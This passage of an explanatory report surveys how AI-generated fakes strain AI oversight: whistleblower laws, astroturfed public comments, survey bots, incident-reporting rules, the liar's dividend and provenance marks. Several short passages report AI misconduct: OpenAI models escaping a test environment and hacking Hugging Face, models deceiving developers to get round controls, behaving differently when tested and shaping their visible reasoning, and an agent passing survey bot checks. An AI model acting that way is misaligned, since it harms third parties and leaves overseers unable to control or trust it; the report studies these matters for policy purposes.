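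The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and more kinds of problem. Whistleblowers would have to prove only that they had raised a security vulnerability or a violation in good faith, not that anyone had broken a law, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further progress by early June 2026.

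*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 whistleblower and AI groups among the bill's supporters. Grassley, its main sponsor, argues that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from going to the government. The OpenAI case makes that plausible. It came more than a year and a half before the delivery-app hoax, so fear of employers was keeping insiders quiet before people had much reason to worry about fake insiders.

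These measures mainly protect people who report to the authorities or within their own company. SB 53 and the Senate bill don't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, and the EU directive protects public disclosures only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. An insider who goes to a newspaper therefore still depends mostly on anonymity, and the newspaper can't order the company to produce the original document.

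### Has AI whistleblowing declined?

No one appears to have measured a decline in genuine AI whistleblowing, and there is no good count that could reveal one. Newspapers rarely publish how many tips they receive, what share are false or how long they spend on each, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have published figures for its tool. Newton reports spending parts of two days on the hoax, which gives a rough idea of the time involved, but his hoaxer was careless and gave up when asked for a name.

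Even a count of published leaks would be hard to interpret. AI companies employ many more people than they did in 2024, so leaks could increase even if individual employees became less willing to talk. New legal protections could also bring in enough reports to hide any drop caused by forgeries. Asking people who considered leaking whether they expected to be believed would reveal more.

SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027. That should provide a first regular count of these reports, though it will leave out employees who went to a newspaper instead.

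## Can regulators rely on public comments and on companies' own reports?

Regulators can gather information without waiting for a leak by inviting the public to comment on proposed rules and by legally requiring companies to report their failures. Almost anyone can submit a public comment, under almost any name. Mandatory reports come from known companies, but those companies decide what to put in them.

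### The South Coast air-quality case

The best-documented recent case of suspicious public comments comes from air-pollution control, not AI oversight. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff proposed rules to encourage a shift from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid a $50 to $500 fee on each gas appliance. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths.

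The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules before the vote, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (the investigation also appeared in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

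The district's staff had already become suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes an email thanking the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask about the comments. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent the comments and three knew nothing about them.

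CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Fast Company's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger had earlier said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 would have had to agree to send a message, which is not implausible for people already on a campaign list.

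### What five replies can show

Some comments carried the names of people who had not knowingly sent them, unless the three people who denied sending comments had all clicked a button on a campaign website and forgotten about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many such comments there were. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of all the listed senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of misattributed comments would run from about 15% to 95%.

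The people who replied were probably not a random sample either. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent the comment themselves. If only 17 of the 172 comments (about 10%) were misattributed, then three of the 17 impersonated people replied, compared with two of the 155 real senders. Impersonated people would have been about 14 times as likely to reply, which is a big difference but a possible one. The bias could also run the other way, because comments sent under invented names would get no reply.

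A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not sent the emails. That makes an innocent explanation less likely, but four people are very few, and the Sierra Club had supported the rules. A hundred replies from a random sample would have given a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The agency called its own result inconclusive, and Nastri told the board in March 2026 that it was considering a "more aggressive" check.

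### Did the comments decide the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was promoting his own work in a sponsored article.

The board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and Floodlight found that a coalition including the gas company had persuaded many of them to do so. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board passed the rules. More than 200 people testified for and against. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, argued that the rules would make household appliances more expensive. The rules needed the votes of at least two of the seven opponents for a majority, and none of the seven appears to have said that the emails decided their vote. The emails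 may well have made the opposition look broader than it was, but the board could easily have voted the same way without them.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports on a similar but smaller campaign near San Francisco. A software company paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council, sent the local air district at least 85 letters opposing a similar rule on water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. The district's staff noted the local opposition and recommended delaying the rule by a year. Few people normally write to an air district, so 85 letters can look like widespread public opposition.

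When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. According to Takemura, CiviClick had also helped produce that campaign's emails.

Asking people whether they took part will not reveal every false comment. Rachel Antell filled in a form on a campaign website to oppose a merger between Paramount and Warner Bros., and the site's AI replaced her statement with a letter supporting the merger. Antell (2026) reports in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* that a spokesperson admitted this "should not have happened". If an official had asked Antell whether she had used the site, she would have said yes.

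### Mass fakery before generative AI

The biggest known case of fake public comments happened in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. About 18 million were fake, and one college student sent millions of them. New York's attorney general later fined companies that had impersonated millions of real people. Techdirt criticized the fines as far too small in *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

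The fake comments in 2017 outnumbered the entire South Coast campaign by about 900 to one, so generative AI did not cause the basic problem. However, many of the 2017 fakes repeated the same text or rearranged phrases from a template, which made them easy to group by computer. A language model can write each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a health-insurance proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments the agency received. When Weiss asked people to pick out the fakes, they did no better than chance.

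California passed SB 1159 in response to the South Coast and Bay Area cases, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments if they don't send many more than an ordinary person would, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

The law may not cover the campaign that inspired it. The bill's author said that AI had generated the campaign's 20,000 comments, but the Los Angeles Times had reported that it was unclear how the campaign used AI. If Clevinger is right that it used none, the ban would not apply even if every sender had been impersonated. The ban would not have applied to the 2017 comments either.

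The law also lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, while public comments are mostly text. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

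Fake comments and the checks meant to stop them may both harm real commenters. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club says that fake comments make all comments less credible and that extra checks will discourage people from taking part.

### Consultations and polls about AI

There appears to be no well-documented case of fake comments distorting a consultation on AI rules. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because hardly anyone seems to have looked. In 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, and the UK government received more than 11,000 responses about AI and copyright. In neither case does anyone appear to have contacted a sample of the named senders to check whether they had written them.

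Fake comments might matter less in consultations about AI, because officials writing technical rules look for arguments and evidence, and a thousand letters repeating an opinion add little of either. They matter more when elected politicians want to know what voters think, though politicians also use opinion polls for that.

Many polls now recruit people who volunteer online for small payments. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers such surveys while posing as a particular kind of person. The agent passed 99.8% of the checks designed to catch bots and careless respondents, and cost about five cents per survey. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

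Polls about AI are often less close than that. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people support a proposed AI rule. Adding 50 fake opponents reduces support from 70% to 67%, and producing a tie takes 400. Generating 400 fake responses would cost only $20, so the main obstacle is getting the fake accounts past the polling company.

Westwood showed that an agent can do this, but there is no reliable estimate of how many already do. People gave false answers to paid online surveys before such agents existed. In 2022 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked online volunteers whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Real people also use AI to help them answer. In a study by Simone Zhang and colleagues, about a third of participants on one survey platform admitted using a language model for open-ended questions.

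Panels that recruit by post from random addresses are safer because nobody can sign up a bot, although a member could still let an AI agent answer. These panels cost more, so AI policymakers will probably have to pay more for reliable polls and have less reason to trust cheap ones.

### What must companies report?

Unlike public comments, mandatory reports don't depend on volunteers. The table shows the main duties to report AI incidents in the EU, California and New York. The EU dates include changes made by the Digital Omnibus, the amending law that also added the ban on nudification apps.

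| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | How fast | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
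| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
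| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | The state government | 72 hours | January 2027 |

For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice specifies how many days count as "undue delay". Companies that signed it promised to submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, is five days.

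All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. Under SB 53 the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened. A company that monitors its systems badly may therefore never have to report an incident.

The definitions also leave out a lot. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

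- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke this.

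Grok's sexualised images would not have qualified, and nor would most of the scams in the AI Incident Database.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so its staff may also have to sort real warnings from AI-written ones.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), a bipartisan bill introduced on 18 June 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI. It would not create a duty to report. The bill also supports common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

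McGregor welcomes this approach. Governments have decades of experience collecting reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies object less to those than to records of harm that could help someone sue them. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and extend the system to other harms later. But if the programme is voluntary, it will get the least information from the companies with the most to hide.

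A competing bill would make reporting compulsory. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, says that developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. That would include dangers a company discovered before anyone was hurt.

### The Hugging Face incident

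In July 2026, during the first year of California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had earlier proposed a broader one, which the governor vetoed. Wiener thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

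OpenAI came to a similar view. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

California acted despite the gap in SB 53. After OpenAI published its own account of the incident, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed the company for information. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, at about the same time, the company was revealing further cases of its AI agents misbehaving.

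In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI may still defeat these claims in court.

The case shows that a regulator with the power to demand information can do a lot once it knows what to ask about. But an attack on another company leaves a victim who can report it. If a model had escaped and damaged only OpenAI's own systems, officials might have depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them.

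### Do these powers make public information unnecessary?

Tip lines and public consultations are filling up with slop. This matters less, though it still matters, if officials can order companies to report failures and can test models themselves. An official who can demand the original document has little to fear from a forged leak, and government testers don't need to read thousands of emails to learn whether a model can break into a computer network.

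The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this kind of testing. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories could have discovered this by using the public versions of the models.

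But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on companies to provide it. Its tests measure what a model can do, but they don't show what the company's managers knew or how customers use the product. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The institute reported the same month that recent models are better able to control what their visible reasoning shows when asked to.

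The car industry shows how a company can mislead regulators. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Regulators had approved the cars on the basis of such tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for an independent non-profit organisation, measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The results led American regulators to question the company, which admitted the cheating in 2015.

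In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could check for them because OpenAI's promise and the documents it did release were public. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders have no similar way to notice that one is missing.

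Evaluators inside the laboratories might notice more. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would place them there. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, an evaluator on site could watch tests as they happen and talk to the staff, which no outside researcher can do now.

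Nuclear power stations in the United States already have resident inspectors from the federal regulator, and their record is mixed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years while inspectors were based at the plant. The operator later admitted it had given the regulator false information about its own inspections, and paid $28 million. An evaluator at an AI laboratory would also depend on the staff to say which tests they had run and which results they had left out, so regulators would still need employees willing to contradict the company.

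## Does awareness of fakes help the accused and hurt honest reporting?

The liar's dividend is the benefit a company gains by calling a real memo or recording a fake. It should grow as people learn how good fakes are. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in a 2018 paper. They expected the public to become "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence", according to Michigan Public's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* (2023).

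The size of the dividend depends on how common fakes are, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 98% of leaked memos are authentic. Accused companies reject every forgery, and they also falsely reject half of the authentic memos. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a memo is authentic after the company has called it a forgery is

0.98 × 0.5 ÷ (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02) = 96%.

The denial lowers the chance that the memo is authentic by only two percentage points. If forgeries become so common that only 80% of memos are authentic, the same denial lowers the chance from 80% to 67%. But if companies deny every memo, real or forged, a denial carries no information, so the chance stays at 80% and guilty companies gain nothing by denying.

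Honest denials sound the same as dishonest ones. DoorDash had good reason to reject the accusations in the delivery-app hoax, but a guilty company could have issued the same statement.

### Testing false denials

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend, distinguish two ways to dismiss true evidence. The accused can create doubt about the facts by pointing out how much fake material there is. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The accused can also rally supporters by blaming opponents for the supposed fake. An American mayor, for instance, said his opponents had released "phony tapes" of him to hijack a public ceremony.

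Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most then saw a reply the researchers had written, while the rest saw none. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support the politician.

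*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in Germany in early 2024. Its 182 participants, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. They had to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some then read an apology, and the others read a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. All participants rated the politician's leadership ability.

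The table gives the effects of false denials in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings vary from person to person. The first six rows come from Schiff and colleagues.

| Evidence | False denial | Compared with | Change in the politician's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Creates doubt | No reply | +0.17 SD |
| Text | Blames opponents | No reply | +0.21 SD |
| Text | Creates doubt | Apology | +0.10 SD |
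| Text | Creates doubt | Plain denial | +0.06 SD, which could be chance |
| Video | Creates doubt | No reply | No clear effect |
| Video | Blames opponents | No reply | No clear effect in 2021, +0.14 SD in November 2022 |
| Video (Grohmann and colleagues) | Creates doubt | Apology | About +1 SD |

The effects for text are large enough to matter in politics. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

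The two teams made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about video. Schiff and colleagues never tested an apology for a scandal on video, and Grohmann and colleagues never tested silence. They could both be right if a deepfake claim helps little more than silence, while admitting to being drunk at work does a lot of damage. The German figures suggest something like this. The false claim made people more likely to think the clip was fake, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the claim's advantage over the apology.

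Attitudes may also have changed between the experiments. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that by 2024 people were more inclined to suspect a deepfake. They add that half of the American videos were already somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. Among the American participants, the share who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022, when blaming opponents worked against video for the first time. That experiment also came just after an election, so greater party loyalty is another possible explanation.

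The comparison with a plain denial matters most for the theory. Politicians could say "I never said that" long before deepfakes existed, so the liar's dividend should be whatever they gain beyond what a plain denial gets them. In the experiment, that extra gain was 0.06 SD, small enough to be due to chance. Plain denials might also work better now that people know about fakes, but Schiff and colleagues could not test that.

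All this evidence is about politicians and the public, not AI companies and the people who oversee them. Leaks from AI companies are mostly documents, and false denials worked best against text. But the denials worked on participants who had only the politician's word. When some participants in one experiment also read a fact-check rejecting the denial, the politician's small gain disappeared. Regulators and judges can go further than a fact-checker, because they can make the accused answer.

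### The Tesla recordings

A California judge did this in a case close to AI oversight. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while he was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. His family sued, arguing that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated what the software could do. They cited recordings of Musk, including one of him telling a conference in 2016 that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person".

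The family asked Tesla to confirm that the recordings were genuine. In an April 2023 court filing, Tesla (2023) replied that it could neither admit nor deny this. It argued that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes, and that anyone who could fake a whole interview could also fake a few words of a real one. Musk could not remember the details.

Yet Tesla also wrote that it did not expect the recordings to have been altered. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* that the company's lawyer told the judge it wasn't suggesting the recordings were deepfakes. Tesla used the possibility of a fake to avoid confirming the evidence, without claiming that it was fake. This argument is safer than a false denial because nobody can prove it wrong.

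Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling". She wrote that accepting it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid answering for it because a recording might be fake. She ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for three hours, but only about whether he had made the statements.

The same order required the family to tell Tesla where they had found each recording, which they had refused to do. They supplied web addresses for all but one, and Tesla compared the online versions with the family's copies. In a later filing, Tesla (2023) said this had let it admit or deny each statement, and asked the judge to cancel Musk's questioning. The prospect of that questioning probably encouraged Tesla to answer, but the web addresses gave it a way to check the recordings.

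The deepfake argument failed, but it took up the family's time. Tesla gave its direct answers on 26 May, three months after the judge first ordered it to look into the recordings again. The family's lawyer called the dispute "very consuming". The judge refused to penalise Tesla, finding that it had made efforts to respond. The jury never had to decide what the recordings proved, because Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

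Two men on trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 made a similar argument about video of themselves, and it failed too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Michigan Public that courts have centuries of practice with forged evidence, going back to faked signatures. Pfefferkorn expects false accusations of fakery to be a bigger problem in court than fakes themselves. If juries start to demand expert proof that every recording is authentic, people who can't afford experts will struggle to use real evidence. A large AI company can nearly always afford more experts than the person suing it.

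### Blaming AI outside the courtroom

Reporters can't put anyone under oath. In September 2025, a video appeared to show someone throwing objects out of a White House window. A White House official told TIME that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance (*Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later, President Donald Trump said the video was probably made by AI. He then told reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (Newsday).

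That video mattered little. During the 2024 election campaign, Trump had also falsely claimed that a picture of a large crowd greeting his opponent, Kamala Harris, was fake, though journalists had verified it, according to DW. Reporters could easily contradict both claims because Trump's own staff had explained the video and thousands of people had seen the crowd, but a lone whistleblower has no such witnesses.

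President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about riots in France in October 2026 are harder to classify. Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the riots but did not say which images he meant, as Popular AI (2026) complained in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*. He may well have been right about some of them. But nobody can check a claim this vague, and it casts doubt on genuine footage. Such claims also make it hard to count how often officials dismiss true evidence.

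### A newspaper's experiment on its readers

False denials should work better on people who already doubt what they see, so it matters how learning about fakes affects trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, about 17,200 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were made by AI. The other asked where similar pictures came from. People answered 28% of the questions correctly in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

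The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 SD and lowered trust in news, including the Süddeutsche, by 0.1 SD. In slides from July 2026, Campante and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller figure for the drop in trust, 0.05 SD. Trust in the Süddeutsche fell by only about 0.02, from around 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Yet people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

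Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every news source less reliable, but affect good sources less. Suppose a reader expects 2 errors in every 100 stories from a good newspaper and 10 in every 100 on social media. After the quiz, the reader expects 4 and 25. The reader now trusts the newspaper less, but would expect 21 more errors per 100 stories after switching to social media, up from 8 before the quiz.

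The extra visits came only from people who already read the newspaper often, and they faded within about three weeks. A follow-up survey of a different group in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. The experiment shows little about people who had no good newspaper to return to. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, notes that people who grow sceptical of the news media turn to alternative channels, some of which check their facts less carefully.

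Some evidence suggests that people become more selective instead of distrusting everything. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which news stories about misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. Most such stories blame social media for the problem, so readers may simply have accepted that explanation.

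### Has trust in news collapsed?

Longer-running surveys don't show a general collapse in trust in news since generative AI became popular. The 2025 *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time. The figure was 44% in 2021 and 40% in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Trust therefore fell before AI fakes became common and then stayed level as they spread.

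The differences between countries were much larger than this change. In Finland, 67% of people trusted most news, compared with 22% in Greece and Hungary. People in all three countries can use the same AI tools, so politics and the quality of the local press probably affect trust much more than AI does.

Trust in news has fallen more steeply in the United States. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 56% of American adults had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, down from 67% that March and 76% in 2016. Much of the decline came before ChatGPT, and Pew's figures don't show how much of the rest was due to AI. Among adults under 30, 51% trusted information from national news organisations and 50% trusted it from social media.

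### Are fears about AI misinformation overblown?

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that these fears are overblown. They expected little effect even if AI made misinformation more plentiful, more convincing or better tailored to each reader. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, and most of their readers had gone looking for them. A real photograph with a false caption could deceive people without any advanced technology. Tailored messages would still have to reach people and persuade them, which is difficult. In 2025 Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence from recent elections and found that AI had not caused the damage many had predicted.

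Newer evidence on persuasion partly contradicts the sceptics. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss politics with chatbots, and reported in 2025 that the conversations changed people's opinions. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little, as the sceptics had expected. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Sceptics can reply that these people had agreed to take part in a study, and that a propagandist would still need to get people's attention.

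A more important limit for AI oversight is that the sceptics' argument assumes false stories are a small share of what people read. That is probably true of news audiences, but it isn't true of every reporting channel. In 2025, AI slop wore out curl's maintainers without having to persuade them. So the sceptics could be right about voters even if AI slop is overwhelming the people who read tips.

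Their reasoning also suggests that warnings about fakes can do more harm than the fakes. In 2022 Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argued that getting people to believe reliable news matters more than getting them to reject false news, because most news is reliable. Suppose 5 stories in 100 are false, and readers believe 60% of the true stories and 30% of the false ones. They believe 57 true stories and 1.5 false ones. If a campaign against deepfakes halved belief in false stories, readers would believe 0.75 fewer of them. If it also reduced belief in true stories from 60% to 55%, readers would believe 4.75 fewer true stories.

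### Distrust and discernment

A fall in trust can mean that people doubt everything more, or that they have become worse at telling true from false. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) separately measures "deception bias", the tendency to think news is false, and "truth discrimination", the ability to tell real news from false news. In its experiment, information about generative AI made news less believable.

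Suppose people believe 80% of true accusations against AI companies and 30% of false ones. After a year of stories about deepfakes, they believe 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. They trust accusers less, but they are now six times as likely to believe a true accusation as a false one, up from less than three times. If they had instead come to believe 30% of both, they could no longer tell true accusations from false ones.

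The second change would do far more damage to oversight. An accuser can win over a cautious but discerning audience with better evidence, such as a second witness or the original file, though this takes more work, as the weak form of the claim about oversight predicts. But if people can't distinguish strong evidence from weak, extra proof doesn't help, and a guilty company fares as well as an innocent one.

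The experiments give more evidence that people become cautious than that they get worse at telling true from false. False denials did not reduce general trust in the media in the German experiment or, compared with silence, in the American ones. The Süddeutsche's readers went back to a source they had good reason to trust. Pew's result for young Americans is more worrying, because people who trust national news organisations and social media equally are ignoring a useful clue about reliability. But equal trust doesn't prove that young people believe the wrong posts, since "social media" covers everything from anonymous rumours to newspapers' own accounts, and was also where people could see for themselves what Grok was producing.

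Some oversight can also continue without much public trust. Pennypacker didn't need the public to believe the recordings of Musk before ordering Tesla to deal with them. But politicians act partly because voters are angry, as they did over Grok's images, and voters who doubt every report are less likely to get angry. Distrust can also prevent leaks, because employees who think newspapers invent stories are unlikely to take information to them.

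## Can provenance marks show which evidence is authentic?

Tesla would have found it much harder to avoid confirming that the recordings of Elon Musk were authentic if the files had carried proof of their origin. Technology companies now offer two kinds of proof, a signed record attached to a file and an invisible watermark in its contents. If a file has neither, software can guess whether AI made it. All three methods help authenticate a file, but people still have to verify what it shows.

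### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. Its members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the process that C2PA describes in its explainer, a news photograph goes through roughly these steps:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single pixel.
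2. The camera puts the hash in a record called a manifest, together with facts such as the time and the camera model.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
4. If an editor changes the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record of the changes, signs it with its own key and keeps the camera's record inside.
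5. A checking tool recalculates the hash, tests the latest signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If everything matches, the person checking sees which camera or program signed the file and what edits it recorded. The photographer's name is optional. The edited file doesn't normally contain the original picture, so people can't test the camera's hash again later and have to rely on the check the editing program made at the time. AI image generators can sign their output too, and the record then identifies the picture as AI-made.

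A valid provenance record is good evidence that a file came from the named device or program and that nobody has changed it since. A missing record proves very little. The first consumer camera to create these records, Leica's M11-P, came out only in October 2023, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Invisible watermarks

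A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound itself. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks images. An encoder slightly alters the pixels of a finished AI picture in a pattern that people can't see, and a matching decoder looks for that pattern. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images alongside C2PA records. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record holds more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

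Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 6 October. A positive result means that an AI tool from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao probably generated or edited the file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the file may come from another company's tool or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark.

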